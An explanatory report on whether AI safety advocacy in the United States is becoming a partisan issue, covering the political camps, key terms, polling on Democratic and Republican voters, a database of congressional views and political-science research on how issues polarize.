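# Partisan polarization and backlash over AI safety advocacy

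## What is AI safety advocacy, and what would it mean for it to become partisan?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to make governments and companies guard against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It developed over roughly two decades in online forums and philosophy departments, with support from a few large donors, and reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2026, the US president, both parties in Congress and many campaign donors were arguing about it. It is not yet clear whether the cause will become identified with one party, as action on climate change largely did.

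The advocates worry mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It could also pursue goals its makers never intended and escape their control. AI that does AI research could bring on these dangers faster than anyone can check them. The worst case, which the field calls existential risk, is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed it, as Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*.

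### What the advocates ask for

The demands range from fairly ordinary regulation to a complete halt in development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is near the ordinary end. The law would cover only developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that spent $100 million or more on training in the past year, which means a handful of companies. Each would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards and report safety incidents promptly. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' practices. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or recall a model, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

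Some of this is no longer controversial, even among the companies it would bind. OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements, with common testing and clear rules for reporting incidents.

Proposals at the other end would pause or prohibit the development of advanced AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction, replied in *TIME* that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut the whole enterprise down. More than 71,000 people have since signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It demands a ban on AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Besides extinction, the reasons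 it lists include economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the word "safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but people define differently. In this report, "safety" means protection against severe or catastrophic harm, which is narrower than much everyday usage.

### The camps in late 2026

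*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide to US AI politics, sorts the participants into six camps, one of which is safety advocates. These advocates want binding rules on frontier developers soon, and the best-funded among them want both parties to take up the issue. They disagree with one another, most of all about Anthropic, which was founded by people who thought OpenAI was too careless. Some see Anthropic as the cautious developer the world needs, while others think it is hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

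AI ethics critics study the harms that AI systems already cause, such as racial bias in facial recognition and court sentencing tools, and want companies held accountable for them now. When the 2023 pause letter came out, some of these critics objected that it focused on speculative dangers instead of present ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe this dispute as a tension between two overlapping communities.

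Left-wing populists focus on who holds power. They think most people are open to AI but not to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. They want to reduce the control a few rich firms have over the economy and politics, mainly through a moratorium on new data centers, though some of them think that is the wrong thing to fight for.

The populist right shares some of that anger, but for different reasons. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists among the populist right's fears an unaccountable elite and the effects of AI on families, children and local communities. Right-wing populist politicians such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri want to limit minors' access to chatbots or the construction of data centers, but their proposals on jobs are vaguer.

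The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who favour light regulation. It has absorbed much of an older online movement, the accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development does the most good and that safety rules mostly do harm. Its members argue that every year of delay means losing lives that AI-assisted medicine might have saved. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which heavy rules suit large incumbents, who can afford lawyers, and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. They add that a state with power over AI could abuse it, and that slowing down in America would give China the lead. They therefore want one light federal law in place of fifty state ones. When the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, replied that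 they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that making regulation a condition of doing so would look like blackmail. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, quote him at length, though they plainly disagree with him.

Pragmatists are the hardest camp to define. Gage says they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns; roughly, they want rules that can pass. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view, that AI is transformative in the way electricity was and that there is no need to talk about superintelligence. Justen points out that nobody is lobbying or raising money for that position.

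Some companies, activists and politicians cross these boundaries. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the main political network opposing strict rules. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found veterans of the conservative Tea Party movement protesting against data centers that the White House wants, and a leading House progressive looking for libertarian Republicans to work with on surveillance.

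### Some terms, and a bike lane

Political scientists have terms for how an issue becomes partisan. A hypothetical town with two parties and a proposal for a bike lane on Main Street can illustrate them.

Partisan polarization is a widening gap between the two parties' positions. Suppose half of each party's voters in a town support a policy. Five years later, 90 percent of one party's voters support it, while the other party's support is still at 50 percent. The parties are now 40 points apart, even though support in the town as a whole has grown.

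Party sorting happens when people's views come to line up with their party, and it can open a gap between the parties even if average opinion doesn't change. Suppose each party has 100 voters, and 50 in each favour the lane. If five years later 80 in one party and 20 in the other favour it, the town still has 100 supporters and 100 opponents, but the gap between the parties has grown from zero to 60 points.

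An elite cue is something a prominent figure says or does that shows followers which position their side takes. For example, a mayor might start cycling to work and call drivers selfish. Her supporters, who had never thought about bike lanes, decide they like them, and her rivals' supporters decide they dislike them.

Salience is how important voters think an issue is compared with others. Two-thirds of the town may want the lane and still vote on schools and taxes, in which case no councillor loses a seat over it. (AI is in something like this position: in September 2026 it ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, by a figure that Hashim and colleagues cite.)

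Backlash is a hostile reaction to an advance or a demand. Suppose cyclists persuade the council to remove every parking space on Main Street, and shopkeepers who had not minded a narrower plan now oppose bike lanes anywhere. A countermovement is organized opposition that forms in response to another movement. The shopkeepers would become one if they founded an association, collected dues and ran candidates for the council.

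Another resident, the owner of the parking garage, would have fought any plan that threatened his business. He also joins the shopkeepers' association and pays most of its bills.

American politics adds three instruments. One is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Trump has used executive orders on AI in quite different ways. In December 2025 he signed one telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them, according to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). In 2026 he signed another that set up voluntary government evaluation of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

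Preemption is a federal rule that blocks states from making their own laws on a subject. The president cannot cancel a state's law by order, which is why the December order sent government lawyers to court. Preemption can be broad or narrow. The tech right wants a federal law that replaces the state ones, while ARI wants a federal minimum. Under ARI's approach, a company that meets the federal standard would also satisfy any state rule that is no stricter, but states could still demand more.

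A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The largest AI political networks each have several. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a pro-safety nonprofit tied to one committee for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Leading the Future, the network that Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund, also has separate arms for the two parties.

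### Three things that "partisan" can mean

Someone who says that AI safety has become partisan may mean that Democratic and Republican voters disagree about it, or that politicians' bills, votes and speeches have split along party lines. They may also mean that people with money and staff have organized to stop safety measures through whichever party will help. These three things often occur together, but they don't have to.

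Politicians can divide along party lines over AI safety even when voters do not. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Trump called the warnings about AI a conspiracy that only China was happy about in September 2026, and that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in November. Yet in polling that Hashim and colleagues cite, 17 percent of both Trump voters and Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Politicians don't always split by party either. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing together for a vote on their AI bill that September, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By 20 November, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with China's president, in remarks that jacquesthibs (2026) collected in *Trump on superintelligence*.

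Organized opposition can exist even when politicians vote almost unanimously. In July 2025 the tech right tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. Some senators might have voted the other way if the vote had been close, but it did not split along party lines.

Democratic and Republican voters might come to differ about AI because they trust universities or technology companies to different degrees, even while their representatives keep passing bills together and no lobby objects. Such a gap among voters alone is hard to find in actual AI politics. Politicians can also split without a lobby's involvement, as when a minority party votes against a bill only because the majority wrote it.

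A hostile super PAC probably doesn't mean that the public has turned against AI safety advocates, and bills they support may fail in committee even when polls are favorable.

### Backlash, or opposition that would have come anyway?

Suppose that advocates publish an alarming letter and a well-funded group appears some months later to fight them. The order of events alone doesn't show that the letter provoked the group. The group might have fought the advocates anyway, just as the garage owner would have fought the bike lane however politely the cyclists had asked.

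Opponents of AI safety rules have motives unrelated to the advocates. One is commercial, since the people who fund Leading the Future have large stakes in AI companies. Another is ideological. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Prospect quotes, condemns "trust and safety" and "risk management", but also "social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism", so he would most likely have disliked AI regulation whoever proposed it. A third is rivalry with China, which Trump gave as a reason not to hold AI back, in remarks that PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Stated motives are weak evidence, though. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and that the camps use the phrase to defend contradictory policies.

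Opposition to a bill counts as backlash against the advocates' conduct only to the extent that it is larger or angrier than it would have been if other people had proposed the same rule in different words. Without this comparison, every campaign against a bill would count as backlash, since in a trivial sense the bill caused it.

Dates are the easiest evidence of backlash to check. Justen, who discloses that a major funder of AI safety work funds his employer, presents accelerationism as part of a backlash to the warnings of 2023, but he dates its beginnings to late 2022, before the pause letter. Both can be true if people joined an existing movement in response to the letter, but the letter cannot have created that movement.

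If donors who oppose AI regulation also fight regulation of other technologies, where no one is talking about extinction, the advocates' rhetoric is probably not what moves them. If commercial interest drives the opposition, it should grow with the cost of a proposed rule, whatever tone the rule's supporters take. If provocation drives it, an inexpensive rule with alarming advocates should draw more opposition than an expensive rule with dull ones. This is hard to test because the costliest proposals tend to come with the most alarming language. The most useful evidence would come from people with no financial or ideological stake who once accepted mild rules and later turned against them.

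The same caution applies to claims of backlash against opponents of AI safety advocacy. Leicht writes in *Failing the Future* that Leading the Future's attacks on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law, brought him support and donations, but adds that safety advocates have an interest in exaggerating the effect. Bores lost his congressional primary. Public First Action's organizers credit their fundraising to anger at such spending, but they also have an incentive to say so.

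Researchers can study voters more cleanly, by randomly assigning people to see a moderate or an extreme demand and then asking what they think of a modest safety rule. They can't randomly assign donors and officials to read a milder open letter, so evidence about those groups has to come from dates, comparisons and what they wrote to one another at the time.

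## How far apart are voters and politicians on AI?

Democratic and Republican voters are almost equally likely to tell pollsters that AI worries them. They differ moderately over whether the government should do more about it, and sharply when the question mentions Donald Trump. Members of Congress sound much further apart than their voters, though the evidence about them is rougher.

### Worry

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned in June 2025, from a sample of 5,023. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, by 59 percent to 46 percent in 2023. Democrats have grown steadily more worried since 2021,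 when the figure was only 31 percent, while Republicans have become less worried since 2023. This may be because the Republican Party won back the White House in that period, but Pew's question can't confirm that.

A University of Wisconsin team asked a different question and got much the same result. In October 2025, 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

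It's less clear that the parties have stayed level since. In October 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, a gap of 12 points, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the gap was only 5 points in June and July, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether AI's impact on the country over ten years would be positive or negative, and 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected it to be negative. Either the parties moved apart in the autumn, or Democrats are readier to call themselves "anxious". Pollsters would have to ask the same question again to find out which.

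### Regulation

The gap is usually larger when pollsters ask what the government should do. In the summer survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In February and March, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought so. The gap went from 24 points to 22, but that change is well within the margin of error on the gap, which is roughly 7 points either way with about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the sample.

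Few of the Republicans who did not say "too little" wanted less regulation. In the summer, 31 percent of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, and only 9 percent thought it had done too much, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. The disagreement among voters is therefore mainly between people who want more rules and people who are content with the current ones. Few people in either party take the accelerationist position that existing rules are already a burden.

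In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast", again a gap of 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same survey, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the two parties hardly differed. This agreement is real, but it doesn't show that the parties would support the same laws. Few people would tell an interviewer that AI should escape human control, even if they opposed a law meant to prevent it.

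When Navigator asked in October whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more, a gap of 13 points. Independents were less keen than either party, at 56 percent. In another poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about a policy closer to what AI safety advocates want, a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favour.

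Support was even higher in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reported on 30 September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Support that high makes a partisan split almost arithmetically impossible. Even if the other 14 percent all belonged to one party that made up a third of the sample, most of that party would still be supporters.

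The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which explains each proposal to respondents and has them deliberate before they answer, found the smallest partisan gaps on policy. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) includes a February 2026 national survey of 2,509 adults on seven proposals. The widest gap was 6 points, on a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, which 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported. Support for labeling deepfakes was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

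These figures should carry less weight, since the programme chose its policies partly because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. It also drew its sample from volunteer online panels. Still, information about a proposal doesn't seem to drive Republicans away from it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties then favoured all five domestic proposals.

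### Where the gap widens

The parties differ more when a question requires people to give something up, names a company, or names a politician.

The partisan gap on international cooperation was larger when a poll made voters choose between cooperation and American independence. In the Maryland survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans wanted the US to work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Respondents could favour such a treaty and still favour American independence. In May 2026, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between coordinating AI rules with other countries and acting independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence, a gap of roughly 20 points, compared with 4 in the Maryland survey.

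Voters' support for caution also seems to depend on whether a poll question says that slowing down could mean falling behind. In a December Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported, 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in every group, preferred a careful approach to managing the risks of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is appealing, and the question didn't mention the possible downsides of care. In September 2026, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Similarly, in the AP-NORC survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats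 to say that competition with other countries should be a high priority, while Democrats were more likely to say so of environmental harm.

Voters' trust in AI regulation depends on which government is doing the regulating. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Respondents were probably giving their opinion of the two governments, since I doubt many had compared American and European AI law.

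Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in how they rate some technology companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By the 2026 poll the gap was 12 points, Axios reported, and it had also grown for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had refused that year to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Reputation scores don't measure views on safety rules, and plenty of people who like OpenAI want the government to regulate it. But if voters come to think of AI firms as Republican companies, their opinions of AI itself may also divide by party.

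Trump's name has a still larger effect, and one poll shows it among the same people. *Trump and AI*, an unsigned results sheet, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026. Asked whether they put safety or innovation first, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety, a gap of 7 points. The gap was 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of.

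However, that 40 percent is low for a Republican president among his own voters. In the same survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his overall job performance, and 42 percent were unsure about his handling of AI. Among the whole public, his rating on AI was poor and probably falling. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57 percent of Americans thought in September that he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March.

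The largest gap comes from a hypothetical question in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. In the spring of 2026, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the eight policy areas tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points, and more people answered "about the same" on AI than on any other area.

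| What people said | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| The US should work on a treaty on large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 82% | 78% | 4 |
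| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Trusts the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
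| Approves of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Harris would have done better on AI regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The surveys differ in method and date, so the exact order in the middle of the table is not very reliable. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large for sampling error to explain. With results this far apart, an advocate who wants to show that AI is bipartisan, or an opponent who wants to show that it isn't, can find a respectable poll to cite.

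### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Pollsters have also asked which party would handle AI better, and the results conflict. In a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September 2026, Republicans led by 42 percent to 40, well within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, 64 percent of whom wanted the government to regulate AI. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead by 42 percent to 29 among registered voters.

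The Democratic share is nearly the same in the Siena and Quinnipiac polls. The Republican share is 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's, and the share who chose neither party is 11 points higher, at 29 percent. Events may explain some of the difference, since Trump was attacking "doomers" online the week the Siena poll came out. But the answers of people with weak opinions also depend heavily on how an interviewer treats "neither" and "don't know".

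The AP-NORC survey suggests that these opinions are weak. It let people say they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did, while only 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither. In an April Fox News poll that pressed nearly everyone to choose a party, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. Democrats probably had a modest edge by the autumn, but neither party had the clear advantage on AI that Democrats have on climate change.

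### How much do voters care?

For most of 2026, AI was not a high priority for voters. In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2 percent of voters named AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2 percent named it second.

Navigator asks people to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, which gives higher numbers, but its polls are more useful for showing the trend. Seven percent picked AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. By then, about as many people picked AI as picked crime or taxes, though 61 percent picked the cost of living. No other issue Navigator tested gained as much that year.

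Some of this attention went to things other than safety. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in the spring and the summer, so it could track individual changes of mind. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. It rose in both parties, reaching 69 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI moved by less than 3 points, which could be chance. Both rounds of interviews took place before September, when warnings from inside the AI companies filled the news. In October, Navigator's respondents ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI, but that category combined cyberattacks and scams with the threat to humanity.

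### Congress

Politicians' views are harder to measure, because politicians seldom answer surveys and have reasons to shade their answers when they do. The most systematic attempt for Congress is a database that NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, compiled in 2026. Its reporter collected members' public statements on AI and the bills they had sponsored, and found enough to classify 256 senators and representatives as generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent critical, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 percent positive. The parties therefore differed by about 45 points on criticism and about 55 on enthusiasm, well above the gap between voters in polls on any question that doesn't name a politician.

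The reporter calls this method inherently subjective, and the numbers should be treated as approximate. The database leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may also be the least partisan about it. A member who sponsored a bill for more safeguards usually counted as critical, and one who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure usually counted as positive, but someone could easily want both. No Republican the reporter interviewed opposed all regulation. The database also does not measure views on frontier AI specifically, so a Democrat who complains about electricity bills could be in the same category as one who fears extinction.

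The reporter then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Many of the Democrats protested. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a public meeting that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands". His office replied with a statement about both exciting innovation and challenges, and the reporter moved him to "mixed". About a dozen Democrats changed category this way. Without those changes the critical share would have been close to 70 percent, so the final figure partly reflects how Democrats want people to see them. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

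The parties in Congress used to cooperate more on AI. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. All 24 members signed on to the recommendations, according to Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force who called the work "a really fun experience". Some cooperation has continued. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

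*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of about 500 elected officials from counties, towns and cities, conducted in the spring of 2022 and again a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, over a year during which ChatGPT was released. Like voters, officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do.

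On AI, these officials were in much the same position as voters. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make any. Nobody had much reason to lobby them. Their views are a fair guide to what Republican officeholders thought of regulation before it became contentious, but are much less useful for understanding Congress now.

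### Why voters can agree while politicians divide

Low salience lets politicians ignore their voters. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but voters can easily prefer such a candidate and still vote for another. If this explanation is right, politicians should move toward their voters' views as salience rises. It doesn't explain why the two groups moved apart in the first place.

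Donors are usually the first explanation people give. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, discussing why Democrats are reluctant to sound hostile to AI, told NOTUS that the AI industry was putting a tremendous amount of money into the 2026 elections and that this "obviously affects members of Congress". If money pulls Democrats toward the industry, it narrows the gap between the parties in Congress. It could still help explain the distance between Republican members and Republican voters, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the sums alone aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

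Loyalty to the president fits the timing better. The task force reported at the end of 2024, Trump took office a few weeks later, and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner has an interest in blaming Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also considered Trump's role important and called his leadership on AI critical. Republican members of Congress have more reason to follow Trump than Republican voters do, because he can back primary challengers against them but can't punish voters for telling pollsters that AI is moving too fast. This would explain why so many Republican voters are unsure about his AI policy while most Republican members in the database are enthusiastic about AI. Loyalty can't be the full explanation, though, because Republican senators voted almost unanimously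 in July 2025 to let states keep regulating AI.

The last explanation is that voters agree less than they seem to. "More regulation" can mean labels on deepfakes to one person and a halt to frontier training to another, and both give the pollster the same answer. A member of Congress has to vote on a bill that specifies who enforces the rules, who pays and what happens to state laws. When pollsters force a choice, as Fox News did on international coordination, the gap among voters grows to about 20 points. That is less than half the gap in the NOTUS database, so vague questions probably hide some of the disagreement but not most of it.

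Many voters have no opinion on preemption, the AI question that Congress has fought over hardest. Annenberg asked in its spring survey whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose the federal government, 15 percent of each party chose the states, and a third of all respondents were not sure.

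## How does a new technology issue become partisan?

People who have no opinion on a question like preemption can quickly adopt one from their party's leaders. Political scientists have a fairly standard account of this process. Politicians from the two parties take visibly different positions. Reporters describe the dispute as one between Democrats and Republicans, so readers learn which party holds which position even if they learn little about the policy. Voters who follow politics notice and mostly adopt their own party's position. Other voters learn the positions later or not at all.

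Researchers developed this account by studying issues such as race, war and taxes. Experiments support some parts of it better than others, and there is still little evidence on AI.

### Hearing a message and accepting it

John Zaller (1992) set out the best-known version in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his model, people receive messages from politicians and the media, accept some of them, and answer pollsters based on whichever accepted messages come to mind at that moment. This last step may partly explain why answers about AI change so much with the wording of the question. People who pay more attention to politics receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that clash with what they already believe, because they are better at spotting them. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting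 it once received.

Suppose that in the hypothetical town with the bike lane, 60 percent of residents in each party like the lane, regardless of how closely they follow local politics. Then the mayor's party endorses it and the rival party opposes it. The chance of hearing what each party said is 80 percent for residents who follow the council closely, 50 percent for those who follow it a little, and 10 percent for those who hardly follow it at all.

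People who hear their own party's position have a 50 percent chance of accepting it. When people hear the other party's position, the chance is only 5 percent among the most attentive, because they know which party it came from. It is 20 percent among the moderately attentive and 30 percent among the least attentive, who may not notice the source.

A close follower's own party has a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of changing their mind, and the other party has a 4 percent chance (0.8 × 0.05). In the mayor's party, 16 of the 40 opponents therefore become supporters, and about two supporters become opponents. In the rival party, 24 of the 60 supporters become opponents, and about two opponents become supporters. Support ends up at about 74 percent in the mayor's party and 38 percent in the rival party, a gap of 36 points.

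| How closely residents follow the council | Chance of hearing each party | Chance their own party changes their mind | Chance the other party changes their mind | Gap between the parties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 80% | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| A little | 50% | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Hardly at all | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

In this example, the gap in each group is the own-party figure minus the other-party figure. The most attentive residents divide first because they hear nearly everything and believe only one side. Their average support falls slightly, from 60 percent to about 56, so nearly all of the change is residents sorting by party. The middle group is the most likely to be swayed by the other party's arguments, because close followers discount them and the least attentive, though easier to persuade, seldom hear them.

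Real surveys show the same pattern. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) examined eight issues in a 2008 survey of registered voters and found that the best-informed Democrats and Republicans agreed most with their parties' positions. The best informed also tended to hold the same combinations of opinions. Among the best-informed quarter, 73 percent of those who did not support higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 percent of those who supported them. No obvious principle connects tax rates to abortion, so people most likely took both positions from the same leaders. But Zaller concedes that well-informed people might also reach similar conclusions independently because they start from similar values.

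He also revised his own theory in that essay. In 1992 he had described experts as the source of the positions that parties adopt, but he now thinks that interest groups and committed activists matter more. He also thinks that politicians often choose their positions by guessing what voters will want, which would mean that they are sometimes following voters when they appear to be leading them. He draws on work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that people readily adopt their leaders' positions but give those opinions little weight when they vote. An AI issue could therefore look thoroughly partisan in surveys without causing any politician to lose an election.

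### How long it can take

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, studied how racial desegregation became a partisan issue in the United States over several decades. They divide the whole process into four steps. First, politicians change position. Voters then come to see a difference between the parties, and they feel warmer or colder toward the parties because of it. Finally, the two parties' supporters hold different views on the issue. An issue can stall at any step, and most never get past the first.

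In 1945 Republicans in Congress voted for desegregation more often than Democrats, many of whom were southerners. The parties' voting records began to change after the 1958 elections, when northern Democrats gained strength. In 1960 a national survey asked which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing. About 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent named the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. The public saw a clear difference only around 1964, when racial liberals and conservatives also began to feel differently about the two parties. The parties in Congress kept moving apart for years afterwards, and the public caught up in bursts. Part of the later change among voters came from generational turnover, as young people joined parties whose positions were by then well known.

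On this timetable, AI is near the second step. Members of Congress already talk about AI differently from one another, but polls conflict on which party voters trust with it. News spreads faster now than in 1960, so the interval could be much shorter. But Carmines and Stimson chose race because it was the issue most likely to realign the parties at the time, and an ordinary technology issue may never get that far.

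### What experiments on party cues have found

A typical experiment shows all participants the same policy and tells a random half which party supports it. Because the split is random, any later difference in opinion between the two groups must come from the label. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, estimate that perhaps hundreds of such experiments have found that these labels, called party cues, change people's opinions. But the size of the effect varies enormously, and recent work has tried to explain why.

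One reason a new issue becomes partisan is that people who know little about a policy tend to follow their party. Chong and Mullinix, writing for LSE (2019), describe an experiment in which Democrats backed either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party favoured. They stopped following their party when the researchers told them that sales taxes fall hardest on people with low incomes. Party cues also had less influence when a policy was obviously liberal or conservative.

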